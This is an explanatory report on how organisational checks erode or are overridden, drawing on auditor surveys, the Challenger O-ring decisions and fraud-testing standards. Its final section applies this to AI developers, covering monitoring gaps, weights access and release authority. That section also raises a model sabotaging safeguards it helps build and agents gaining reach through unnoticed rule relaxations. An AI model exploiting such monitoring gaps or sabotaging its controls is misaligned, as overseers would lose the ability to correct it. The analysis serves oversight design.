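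Experience doesn't correct the habit of skipping counts. If one delivery in 200 is short and a clerk skips 50 counts, there is a 78% chance that all 50 deliveries were complete. In the other 22% of cases at least one was short, but the clerk doesn't find out because he didn't count it. Either way, the clerk concludes that skipping the counts did no harm.

### Auditors who sign for work they haven't done

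The best evidence on how checks wear down comes from outside auditors. An audit firm gives its staff a list of tests and a budget of hours, and they sign off on each step as they finish it. "Premature sign-off" means signing off on a required step without completing it or noting the omission.

Otley and Pierce (1996), in *Auditor time budget pressure*, surveyed senior auditors in Ireland and found that such behaviour increased sharply as budgets came to seem unattainable. Clients' expectations about fees were one influence on whether a budget seemed attainable. Pierce and Sweeney (2003), in *Auditor Responses to Cost Controls*, put similar questions to junior and senior auditors at four large Irish firms in 1999 and received 130 usable replies.

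| What auditors reported | Otley and Pierce | Pierce and Sweeney |
|---|---|---|
| Had ever signed off a step prematurely | 60% | 72% |
| At least sometimes cut quality to meet a tight budget | 36% | 19% |
| At least sometimes under-reported their hours | 55% | 39% |
| Unreported hours, as a share of hours correctly charged | 10.9% | 5.4% |

In the later survey, fewer auditors blamed tight budgets for poor work, but more had signed off prematurely. The average frequency of premature sign-off barely changed. Pierce and Sweeney infer that something besides tight budgets was causing it. Habit could be an explanation, since auditors can keep taking a shortcut after the pressure that led to it has eased. But neither survey followed the same people over time, and 59% of the auditors who received the later questionnaire didn't return a usable one.

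The auditors thought premature sign-off was worst in tests of clients' internal controls, where 63% said it happened at least sometimes, compared with 26% for cash. Control testing also produced the most paperwork, but extensive paperwork is weak evidence that anyone did the tests. Where staff documented control tests more fully, they reported slightly less premature sign-off, but the correlation of −0.196 accounts for only about 4% of the variation. And 29% of the auditors at least sometimes copied the previous year's documents without properly considering what had changed.

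More recently, *Auditors' self-assessment of engagement quality and the role of stakeholder priority* surveyed 251 auditors from 101 teams at one of the four largest audit firms in Sweden. Each answered questions about a single audit from 2015–16. Of the 251, 133 (53%) reported that someone on their team had signed off unfinished steps, yet 214 rated the audit's quality at 4 or 5 out of 5. Since only 37 gave lower ratings, at least 96 auditors must have reported premature sign-off and still rated the audit highly. Those who reported more of it tended to give lower ratings, but many evidently thought a good audit could include some.

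The share of auditors who admit to signing off prematurely varies too much between surveys for any one figure to be taken as the true rate. Pierce and Sweeney cite surveys in which 25% of American auditors and 8% of French ones admitted ever doing it. Arnold, Bernardi and colleagues (2002), in *Underreporting of Audit Time and Premature Sign-Off in Western Europe*, cite another American survey in which 78% admitted doing it in the past year. In Nehme, Michael and Haslam (2022), *The impact of time budget and time deadline pressures on audit behaviour*, 145 auditors at the four largest British firms generally denied recording work they hadn't done, but admitted under-reporting their hours.

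Some of this variation probably reflects how candid the respondents were. Among the Irish auditors in 1999, 28% said they never signed off prematurely, but only 6% thought that auditors in general never did.

Thomson Reuters' *Global audit regulators report slight rise in inspection findings in 2025 survey* reports that regulators inspected the files of 836 audits of listed companies and found that in 292 of them (35%) the auditors lacked sufficient evidence in at least one place. IFIAR, the international forum of audit regulators that collects these figures, says the share has risen since 2022. But Thomson Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* reports that the deficiency rate at KPMG's American firm fell from 26% in 2023 to 13% in 2025. These figures don't show whether the auditors lacked evidence because of haste or poor judgement.

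### Does one shortcut lead to another?

Under-reporting hours seems milder than premature sign-off, because the auditor does the work and only hides how long it took. Arnold and colleagues draw on an argument that small transgressions dull people's sense of right and wrong, so that under-reporting would make premature sign-off more likely later, but the evidence for this is weak. In their experiment, 200 partners and managers in seven European countries judged a hypothetical case. When the auditor had a history of missing budgets, they thought under-reporting was more likely, but not premature sign-off. Among the Irish auditors surveyed in 1999, the correlation between the two practices was close to zero (0.065).

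Shortcuts in the audit work itself tended to occur together. For example, auditors who accepted weak explanations from clients were more likely to review documents superficially (a correlation of 0.425). The surveys don't show which came first, or whether some teams tolerated every kind of shortcut. Willett and Page (1996), in *A survey of time budget pressure and irregular auditing practices*, found more irregular auditing where staff thought their firm accepted shortcuts, as well as where budgets were tight.

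Under-reporting can also do damage by shrinking next year's budget. Suppose a set of tests takes 100 hours and the staff record 95. The firm then budgets 95 hours for next year and sets its fee to match. The tests still take 100 hours, so the staff have to hide five again to stay within the budget, and an auditor who honestly records all 100 looks slow. Pierce and Sweeney (2004), in *Cost-quality conflict in audit firms*, link under-reporting to how firms evaluate performance as well as to time pressure. If the firm sees that the staff met the budget and cuts it to 90 hours, they have to hide ten. At some point the staff will be unable to work any more unrecorded hours and will start dropping tests.

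### Testing the effect of time

In *The Effect of Risk Misstatement on the Propensity to Commit Reduced Audit Quality Acts*, Coram, Ng and Woodliff used an experiment to test whether time pressure causes auditors to take shortcuts. Surveys can't establish this, because a badly run firm might have both tight budgets and careless staff. They gave different groups of auditors a case with high or low time pressure and a high or low risk that the accounts were wrong. Each auditor then considered two shortcuts: accepting doubtful evidence, and testing only part of a selected sample.

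Nehme and colleagues found that auditors under time pressure were less likely to cut samples when risk was higher. Time pressure also directly affected whether they accepted doubtful evidence, and higher risk did not make them less likely to accept it. Cutting samples where errors are unlikely is a fairly sensible way to save time. Accepting doubtful evidence regardless of risk is more worrying, because the staff at Société Générale and the auditors at HealthSouth also missed frauds by believing the explanations they received. But the experiment measured what auditors said they would do, without a real client waiting for an answer.

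In the United States, the SEC shortened the time that larger listed companies had to file their annual reports, first from 90 days to 75 and later to 60 for the largest. Lambert, Jones and colleagues found in *Audit time pressure and earnings quality* (2017) that the shorter deadlines lowered the quality of reported earnings, which they interpret as a sign of worse audits. The effect appeared only where auditors actually had fewer days to finish. It was stronger after the first change than after the second, and stronger at the smaller of the companies subject to the new deadlines.

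Neither auditors nor their clients chose these deadlines, which makes the evidence better than a survey's. The effect also appeared only where audits became shorter, which suggests that lack of time was the cause. But companies' own accountants had less time too, so some of the harm may have occurred before the auditors arrived. *Unexpected Consequences* adds that other new rules increased the work in the same period, and that the strain on audit firms' staff harmed clients whose own deadlines hadn't changed. Comparing those clients with companies whose deadlines did change could therefore understate the damage.

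Lambert and colleagues surveyed 32 retired audit partners, who said time pressure made it harder to obtain and evaluate complex valuations, such as those for pensions and goodwill, and to agree with the client on corrections. This work involves the estimates that managers can most easily bias, so a deadline may weaken the audit where override is hardest to detect.

### Targets and fraud

Pressure can lead people to commit fraud as well as take shortcuts. ACFE asked its examiners about 20 warning signs in the culprits' behaviour. Excessive pressure from within the organisation appeared in 16% of financial statement frauds but 5% of all cases. Cases with this sign also had the highest median loss, at $532,000, ahead of those involving past legal problems, at $400,000.

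The loss figure partly reflects the kind of fraud, since pressure was more common in financial statement frauds, which had a median loss of $1 million. The 16% is probably only about two dozen cases, because just 6% of the 2,402 frauds involved financial statements. A manager caught inflating sales also has good reason to tell the examiner about an impossible target. The figures fit cases like Toshiba's, but examiners didn't report this pressure in 84% of financial statement frauds.

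### Challenger: damage that became acceptable

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings and used putty to keep the gas away from the rings.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes the years before the accident as a "normalization of deviance". Engineers and managers at Thiokol and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center kept finding unexpected damage. Each time, they analysed it, judged it acceptable, and treated that judgement as the starting point for the next flight. Vaughan argues that they were following NASA's rules and didn't knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

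Much of the record fits this account. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) describes how gas burned two O-rings on a flight in February 1984. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring could still seal after losing 0.095 inches. Marshall concluded in its problem report that the damage was no reason to stop flying. In effect, people who had expected no damage now accepted damage that could come within 0.005 inches of the tested limit.

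In January 1985, during the coldest shuttle launch up to that point, heat reached a backup O-ring for the first time. Seven of the next nine flights returned with eroded O-rings or soot behind the rings, and all nine landed safely.

One of the checks made the problem worse. Before each flight, technicians forced air into the joints to test for leaks. At higher pressure, the air blew holes in the putty that could let hot gas reach the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure for the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage in those joints rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Thiokol and NASA knew the test could cause damage, but they kept the higher pressure to make sure the joints passed.

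In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a formal constraint on launches because of the O-rings, then waived it for six flights in a row. The Rogers Commission found that the senior managers responsible for approving Challenger's flight knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. The several inches of paperwork certifying that the shuttle was ready did not mention the O-ring problem. People outside the project might have asked about it, but the commission concluded that NASA's safety program had become ineffective since the Apollo years.

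The decision made the night before the launch is harder to describe as drift. With temperatures in the twenties forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. Managers at Marshall challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it even though their engineers still objected. Stanley Reinartz, Marshall's shuttle projects manager, told the Commission that he had decided not to take the matter to the next level of management.

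Critics think Vaughan's account understates this deliberate pressure. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, says the Commission also held that managers at both organisations knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous. Pressure may also have played a part in 1983, when, according to two NASA officials, a waiver for the joints was approved so that a flight could take place the following week. The official who signed the waiver denied any connection.

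In Vaughan's defence, the engineers' data on cold were weak, since soot had also got past O-rings on a flight at 75°F, and Marshall's managers routinely challenged contractors' data. But contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe, and Thiokol's head of engineering later testified that he had felt he had to prove this one was unsafe. Vaughan explains well why burned O-rings seemed ordinary by 1986, but the pressure that night better explains why Thiokol's managers rejected their own engineers' advice.

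### Is erosion a slow form of override?

When a deadline weakens a check, the result can sometimes be fairly treated as management override, because someone set that deadline. It depends on who set it and whether they knew about the checking it would displace.

The SEC wanted investors to have information sooner and did not intend for auditors to skip tests, so the resulting loss of quality is erosion. By contrast, a company's managers may announce the year's profit before the auditors finish so that any later correction would embarrass everyone. *An Investigation of Auditors' Judgments When Companies Release Earnings Before Audit Completion* reports an experiment with audit partners and senior managers in which such an announcement made auditors less likely to recommend corrections, though an active audit committee removed the effect. Managers who announced early to discourage corrections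 would be overriding the audit without giving anyone an order.

Audit firms fall somewhere between these cases. Their partners set the time budgets, and most partners once had to work to such budgets themselves. Pierce and Sweeney cite McNair's argument that ambivalence about cost and quality is useful to firms because it lets them protect their reputation formally while staying profitable informally. If partners know that staff drop tests to meet the budget and they leave the budget unchanged, they have in effect made an unrecorded decision to accept the dropped tests.

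A manager who knowingly cuts back a check to meet a deadline isn't always overriding it, because every deadline displaces some work and managers have to choose what. A warehouse manager who halves the stock counts during a busy week, records the reason and has internal audit review the decision has made an authorised exception. If the manager halves the counts and lets the finance director go on believing that staff count every pallet, that is override. If the clerk has stopped counting and the manager doesn't know, that is erosion. The same distinctions apply when an AI developer shortens its safety tests to meet a release date.

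Erosion is best treated as a separate way for checks to fail, but it can become override once the person who set the deadline learns that it is weakening the check and hides this. An investigator should look for the first time someone told that person about the problem. Some managers will avoid being told, so the investigator should also work out what they could have learned by asking. The distinction matters because more staff or a later deadline can fix erosion, but neither will stop a manager who wants the check to fail.

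### Measurable signs

A reviewer can look for erosion before anything goes wrong. The figures in this table are invented.

| Sign | What would be worrying | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Review time per item | The median falls from three minutes to twenty seconds, especially near the end of a quarter | Better software or simpler items |
| Approvals without comment | The share with no question or correction rises from 80% to 99% | Staff are submitting better work |
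| Overdue tests | The backlog grows, and managers keep moving the due dates | A key employee is ill |
| Exceptions renewed without review | The same person extends a waiver several times without new evidence | The original reason still applies |

The last two signs were visible before the Challenger accident. NASA headquarters had asked for a review of the joints by 30 May 1984, and the Rogers Commission found that the final response came on 19 August 1985, almost fifteen months late. Mulloy's six waivers were also on record, but the people who could have questioned them didn't know to look for them.

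Each figure is most useful when compared with the same team's earlier work and with quieter weeks. If review time falls only before deadlines, haste is a better explanation than new software. The reviewer should take the times from system logs, because the Irish surveys suggest that staff under pressure also misreport their hours. Staff who learn that their comments are being counted may start typing "checked" in every box, so the reviewer should also read a sample of the comments.

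Simple arithmetic can also show that staff don't have time to do a check properly. If comparing an order, a receiving note and an invoice takes two minutes, a clerk can check at most 240 invoices in an eight-hour day with no breaks. A clerk who approves 300 in that time must be approving at least 60 without a full comparison.

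## How to test for override and collusion

The system log shows when a clerk approves 300 invoices a day, but people who collude or override a control try to leave no evidence. Some of them are the people a tester would normally ask for records and explanations, so the tester has to plan for the possibility that they will lie.

1. Start from the list of people who could defeat each check, and look for evidence that none of them controls.
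2. Write down what a fraud would look like in the records before asking anyone to explain them, because a plausible explanation can change what the tester looks for.
3. Get the complete records straight from the system, and choose a sample without telling the people who made them.
4. Test for override by examining accounting entries, past estimates and unusual transactions.
5. Test for collusion by comparing the records with evidence from people outside the suspected group.
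6. Pursue contradictions, and report suspicions to somebody who couldn't have taken part.

The three tests in step four come from AS 2401, the PCAOB fraud standard for auditors of US-listed companies. Under the same standard, auditors should report any fraud involving senior managers directly to the audit committee.

### Why auditors presume a risk of override

The PCAOB gives two reasons for requiring specific tests for override. Managers can falsify records, or get staff to do it, while the controls still appear to work. Override can also happen in unpredictable ways, so an auditor can't rule it out by testing the controls.

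The international counterpart of AS 2401 is *ISA 240 (Revised)*, a fraud standard that the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) published in 2025. More than 130 jurisdictions use the board's standards. Under ISA 240, auditors must treat override as a fraud risk in every audit, however unlikely they think it is. They must also presume a risk of fraud in how a company records revenue, but they can set that presumption aside in limited circumstances.

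The stricter rule for override makes sense because an auditor's opinion of the managers comes partly from the managers. If auditors could skip the tests whenever managers made a good impression, the most persuasive liars would escape them. But honest companies also pay for tests they don't need. The presumption doesn't accuse managers of wrongdoing, and the PCAOB tells auditors to assume neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest.

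### Three tests for override

The first test looks for false journal entries. The auditor finds out who can make entries and whose approval they need, asks the staff who process them about anything unusual, and then examines the support for a selection. The PCAOB lists features that false entries often share:

- they use accounts that staff seldom touch;
- the person who made them doesn't usually make entries;
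- they date from the end of the period or later, with little or no explanation;
- the amounts are round or share the same ending.

The auditor also has to look at adjustments that never appear in the ledger because managers make them directly in the draft financial statements. The auditor has to test individual entries even where the controls over entries seem effective.

WorldCom's false entries would have stood out on this list, but its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, couldn't get into the ledger. ISA 240 requires evidence that the auditor has the full set of entries. The auditor can get this evidence by adding up the entries for each account and checking whether they explain the change between its opening and closing balances. If someone removes false sales of $3 million from the list, the remaining entries will fall $3 million short of the reported sales.

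The second test compares last year's estimates with what happened. Suppose the finance director estimated that customers would leave $40,000 unpaid, and they left $100,000 unpaid. One such miss may be bad luck. But if the company made ten estimates, each equally likely to err in either direction, there is only about a 1% chance that nine or more would err in the direction that raised profit.

The 1% figure holds only if the errors are independent, and a recession can make many estimates wrong at once. The PCAOB also says the comparison isn't meant to second-guess judgements that auditors made with the information they had at the time. A manager can also avoid the test by biasing a new kind of estimate, which has no past results to compare.

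In the third test, the auditor finds out why the company made an unusual transaction. The auditor reads the contract, checks who approved it, and finds out whether the other party could afford it. The PCAOB's warning signs include a deal that is needlessly complex, one that lets the company reach a target, and one that the parties reverse soon after the period ends. The year-end sale of the warehouse, with a secret promise to buy it back, would show at least the last two. The buyer might deny in writing that the promise exists, so the auditor should also check what the company bought early in the new year.

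### Finding 50 false entries in a million

Suppose a company makes one million entries in a year, and 50 are false. A tester who inspects 100 at random has about a 0.5% chance of finding a false entry.

Now suppose a filter based on the PCAOB's list flags 20,000 entries, including 30 of the false ones, and the tester inspects 100 of the flagged entries at random. Each of the 30 has a 99.5% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance of seeing at least one is about

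1 − 0.995³⁰ = 14%

| Entries flagged | False entries among them | Entries inspected | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 50 | 100 | 0.5% |
| 20,000 | 30 | 100 | 14% |
| 20,000 | 50 | 100 | 22% |
| 20,000 | 30 | 500 | 53% |
| 20,000 | 30 | 1,900 | 95% |
| 2,000 | 30 | 100 | 79% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 100 | 64% |

A filter that catches all 50 false entries but still flags 20,000 raises the chance only to 22%. Cutting the number of flagged entries to 2,000 raises it to 79%, or 64% if the narrower filter also loses ten of the 30 false entries. A tester with little time therefore gains more from reducing false alarms than from catching every false entry. Combining criteria can reduce false alarms, for example by flagging only entries that have no explanation and were made after the period closed.

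Inspecting more entries also works, but it is slow. At 15 minutes each, 100 entries take 25 hours, and 1,900 take about twelve working weeks.

A narrow filter is also easier to evade once people know its criteria. HealthSouth's accountants, for example, evaded their auditors' size threshold. The tester should therefore change the criteria from year to year and inspect some entries that the filter didn't flag.

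These figures hold only if the tester recognises a false entry on seeing it. The PCAOB says that auditors rarely authenticate documents and aren't trained to do so. If forged invoices fool the tester half the time, the 14% falls to about 7%.

A clean sample may therefore be only weak evidence against fraud. Suppose the tester initially thinks there is a 10% chance of a fraud this size. Finding 100 clean entries in a sample from the first filter should lower that estimate only to about 9%, while the same result from the filter that flags 2,000 entries, 30 of them false, should lower it to about 2%.

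### What ISA 240 (Revised) changes

The revised standard applies to audits of periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. For companies with a calendar financial year, it will first apply to audits of the 2027 accounts, which will mostly finish in 2028. The IAASB has encouraged jurisdictions to consider adopting it early.

The three override tests remain, with stronger requirements for testing journal entries and reviewing estimates. Other changes require auditors to design tests that don't favour evidence supporting the managers' account. Before finishing, auditors must "stand back" and decide whether their view of the fraud risks still holds and whether they have enough evidence. They must also find out how the company's whistleblower program works, if it has one.

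According to the IAASB, auditors of listed companies will ordinarily include fraud among the matters they describe in their published reports, under a heading that makes clear it concerns fraud.

It is too early to know whether the new standard will expose more fraud. Inspectors already find that many audits lack enough evidence, so how well auditors follow the standard may matter more than its wording. According to the guidance in ISA 240, questioning managers can help auditors assess the risk of fraud by employees, but is unlikely to help with fraud by the managers themselves.

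### Testing for collusion

Collusion can mislead even an auditor who does everything properly. The PCAOB warns that several employees may give the same false explanation, and that an outsider may send a false confirmation. If the warehouse clerk and the supplier both say that fifty laptops arrived, and the receiving note shows the same, the tester seems to have three pieces of evidence. These count as only one if the clerk and the supplier are splitting the money. The tester therefore needs at least some evidence from outside the minimum coalition.

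The tester can get evidence directly from outsiders, without letting anyone in the company choose the address or handle the reply. The PCAOB suggests telephoning major customers and suppliers as well as writing to them, and asking customers whether any side agreements exist. Outside confirmation fails when the outsider is part of the scheme, as with Wirecard's false confirmations, or signs the form without checking it. It helps to ask someone who has nothing to gain, which for the laptops could be the haulage company, as it may have recorded how many boxes it carried.

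Surprise visits work best when testers count the stock at every site on the same day, so that nobody can move laptops between warehouses ahead of them. The PCAOB also suggests opening boxes and looking for hollow spaces inside stacks. A visit can fail if a receptionist warns the warehouse, or if someone claims the missing goods are on a lorry. A visit also shows only what is there that day, so it won't reveal last month's short delivery if someone has since written off the missing laptops.

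Data matching compares lists that different people keep. A tester might look for suppliers that share a bank account or address with an employee. In an example in ISA 240, managers notice unusually large payments to recently added suppliers and discover that purchasing staff had colluded with those suppliers. Conspirators can avoid detection by using a cousin's account or working through a long-established supplier. A match can also be innocent, for example when an employee's spouse runs a legitimate catering firm, so each one needs checking before anyone makes an accusation.

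Separate interviews help expose collusion because it is easier to agree on a story than on all its details. The tester can ask the clerk and the buyer, on the same morning, which driver came, who opened the boxes and where they put the laptops. ISA 240 requires auditors to investigate inconsistent answers. But conspirators can rehearse or claim to have forgotten. Honest people also remember the same delivery differently, so answers in identical words may be more suspicious than answers that differ a little.

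Using several methods helps if no single weakness defeats them all. If each of the four has a 30% chance of exposing a scheme, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 76%. That chance could be much lower if the head of purchasing learns the whole test plan in advance.

### What brings frauds to light

In the 2026 ACFE survey, tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit (15%), the next most common method. Reviews by managers exposed 13%, and outside auditors fewer than 5%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Outside auditors look for errors big enough to mislead investors, and the typical fraud in the survey was fairly small, so their low figure isn't necessarily a sign of poor work.

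Fraud training may increase tips, but ACFE's figures are weak evidence that it doubles the rate. ACFE says that employees with training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip, because 71% of the employees who tipped had received training and 29% had not. But 67% of the organisations in the survey trained their employees, so we would expect a figure close to 71% even if training made no difference.

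Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied much larger frauds. Their 216 cases, from 1996 to 2004, involved American companies with assets of more than $750 million. They read about 800 news items per case to identify who first exposed the fraud. They credited employees with 17%, the media with 13%, industry regulators with 13%, auditors with 10% and the SEC with 7%.

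These percentages leave out the cases that the companies' own governance exposed. According to the online magazine Business Ethics (2010), there were 64 such cases among the 216, and the published shares add up to about 100% only across the other 152. Of all 216 cases, employees exposed about 12% and auditors about 7%. The employees' share may be too low, because when an employee secretly tips off a journalist, the journalist gets the credit.

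Money seems to encourage employees to come forward. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers, and many health-care frauds qualify because the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. Without such a reward, staying quiet may be the sensible choice. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name was public, the employee was allegedly fired, quit under duress or lost significant responsibilities.

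Auditors' share of the cases rose from 6% to 24% after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Dyck and colleagues link this rise to an American auditing standard of October 2002, a predecessor of AS 2401. That is encouraging for the override tests, but auditors had other reasons to be careful that year, including the recent collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen.

### How much fraud stays hidden

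Andersen's collapse also gave researchers a way to estimate how many frauds go undetected. Its former clients needed new auditors, who had strong reason to look hard for fraud, and journalists and investors were suspicious of these companies too. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) compared the frauds found at these companies with those found at other large companies in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*.

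Suppose investigators expose fraud at 3% of Andersen's former clients and 1% of other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, and extra scrutiny exposed all of it at Andersen's former clients, ordinary scrutiny exposes only one fraud in three.

The 2023 study's best estimate was also about one in three (95% confidence interval: 24% to 45%). From this, Dyck and colleagues calculated that about 10% of large American public companies commit securities fraud in an average year (interval: 7% to 14%). They mean alleged fraud, because the companies settled the cases and no court decided whether anyone intended to deceive.

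The method works only if Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies beforehand, and several measures of accounting manipulation from 1998 to 2000 support this. If the extra scrutiny missed some frauds, the true detection rate is below one in three. But the new auditors may have treated borderline accounting as misconduct to protect themselves, which would make hidden fraud look more common than it was. The estimate is also for companies of about twenty years ago. It varies with the definition of fraud, from 29% for frauds that auditors exposed to 52% for cases that led to SEC enforcement releases.

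Finding a third of the frauds could mean finding much more or less than a third of the money. In *Fraud Power Laws*, the largest 20% of detected misstatements that raised income account for 92% of the total amount. The hidden frauds could add up to a modest sum if most are small, but a few very large ones would make it much larger.

### Do controls reduce losses?

ACFE also compared the median loss at organisations that had a control with the median loss at those that didn't.

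| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Difference | Organisations with under 100 staff that had it | Larger organisations that had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 55% | 41% | 79% |
| Data monitoring | $70,000 | $150,000 | 53% | 17% | 58% |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 50% | 16% | 52% |
| Job rotation or compulsory leave | $65,000 | $128,000 | 49% | 8% | 32% |
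| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 50% | 57% | 95% |

ACFE calls the first three the "most effective" controls, but the comparison doesn't show that they caused the lower losses. A code of conduct is associated with as large a difference in losses as surprise audits, even though a code can't check stock the way an audit can. Organisations with a code are probably also better run in other ways, and the same may be true of those that carry out surprise audits. All 18 controls in the survey, including employee support programs, were associated with lower losses. If the first four percentages were separate causal effects, adopting all four controls would cut the typical loss by about 95%, which is hard to believe.

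Larger organisations have more of every control, but size probably explains only part of the difference. The median loss was $126,000 at the smallest organisations and between $100,000 and $123,000 at the larger ones.

Another problem is that the survey includes only detected frauds. Suppose two companies each suffer three frauds, of $50,000, $150,000 and $250,000. The company without surprise audits never discovers the smallest, so its median known loss is $200,000. The company with surprise audits finds all three, so its median is $150,000. The audits appear to have cut the median loss by 25%, although both companies lost the same amount. The survey can also understate a control's value, because it omits the frauds that the control prevented.

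A company with forty warehouses could get better evidence by choosing twenty at random for surprise counts. At the end of the year, it would need to have the same outside team count the stock at all forty on the same day. It couldn't rely on the losses staff reported during the year, because the surprise counts would probably uncover more of the losses at the twenty selected warehouses.

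## Who can switch off the checks on an AI system

The five steps for finding out who could defeat a company's checks also work for an AI developer. Its most valuable assets include model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A reviewer would also list the decision to release a model, because a bad release can harm people outside the company.

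In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) mapped the controls of a generic AI developer, based on the public policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and on risk reports and legislation. They focused mainly on AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, and on what could go wrong when agents change the developer's own code.

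The table combines their map with the companies' own rules. Developers rarely publish who can reconfigure a check, so several entries in the last two columns are inferences from how companies usually run such systems.

| Check | Who performs it | Who can waive or reconfigure it | Who would learn of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests before release | The developer's researchers, sometimes with outside testers | Managers who set the tests' scope and deadline | The safety committee, if the test report mentions it |
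| Safety committee | Senior employees | Company leaders, who can reject its advice or reorganise it | The board, if someone tells it |
| Release decision | Company leaders | The same leaders | The board, sometimes only afterwards |
| Usage monitoring | Software, and staff who answer its alerts | Whoever sets its coverage and thresholds | Possibly nobody outside that team |
| Logs | Software | Systems administrators | Anyone who holds a second copy |
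| Access to weights | Software, and employees who approve requests | Whoever writes the access policy | Security staff who read the access log |
| Outside evaluation | Outside evaluators | The developer, which usually grants the access | The evaluators, and the public if they can publish |

Carlucci and colleagues listed about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in the public record. Developers describe their technical controls in some detail, but they do not name who is responsible for maintaining the access policy, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a model, or reporting incidents.

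The public record also describes software that limits what agents can do, but it doesn't identify who writes the software's rules. Whoever writes them is in the same position as the laptop company's systems administrator. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so they could approve fifty small, individually reasonable relaxations of the rules without noticing that the agents can now reach almost everything.

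Someone at the generic developer can temporarily widen a model's use before an audit, but the public rules don't identify anyone who can narrow it again. Carlucci and colleagues stress that real companies may have such people, and that other analysts might map these powers differently. A reviewer with inside access could settle most of these points by asking who holds each power.

The model itself also belongs in the matrix. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company used Claude Opus 4.6 for model training, security and deployment safeguards in February 2026, sometimes without a human operator. The model therefore did some of the work on the controls that limit models. Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible", partly because it had found no sign of consistent dangerous goals.

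### Monitoring and access to weights

Monitoring is probably the easiest check to leave off unnoticed, because work continues without it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that until August 2026 the company concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. By November it was monitoring all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

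Monitoring with full coverage can still be too slow. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds could take 360 actions in those 60 minutes.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company protects the weights of unreleased models with approval by several people and detailed logs. On paper, at least two people would have to collude to get around these controls, unless the person who writes the access policy can also exempt someone from it.

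Senior insiders are harder to stop. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its main security standard must withstand. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the dangers it was guarding against at that level mostly didn't depend on theft. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers restrict what insiders can do, "up to and including the company's CEO". A control against override should cover the CEO, but this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it if other developers don't.

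### Who advises and who decides

At OpenAI, senior staff in the Safety Advisory Group recommend which safeguards a model needs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's leaders can approve or reject this advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. The committee can also delay a major release until the company resolves its safety concerns, according to OpenAI's (2025) progress report for a summit in Paris.

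The advisers can't stop a release, so the leaders alone can switch off the checks unless the board committee intervenes. The committee can intervene only if it hears about the problem, and much of what it knows probably comes from the people it oversees. WorldCom's audit committee had the same difficulty.

Anthropic's experts write a risk report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, receive the report, the decision and the colleagues' comments afterwards.

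At Anthropic, at least two people would therefore have to agree to switch off the checks. The chief executive could come close to doing it alone if he can dismiss the officer, but the policy doesn't settle who has that power. The officer also approves releases, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives complaints about breaches, duties that a reviewer would rather see divided among different people.

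Anthropic has some compensating controls. Complaints about the officer go to at least one board member, staff can complain to an executive who doesn't report to the officer, and at least 200 employees see the unredacted risk report. About once a year, an outside firm also checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but it does not judge whether the decisions were good.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework left the approval of safety plans to internal corporate councils. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of the three companies' policies, found that all of them expressed an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties, which is much weaker than a rule that a named person must agree.

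In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stronger arrangement for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It recommends that developers write a structured argument that a training run is safe before continuing it. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), several senior managers, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the argument, and any one of them could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

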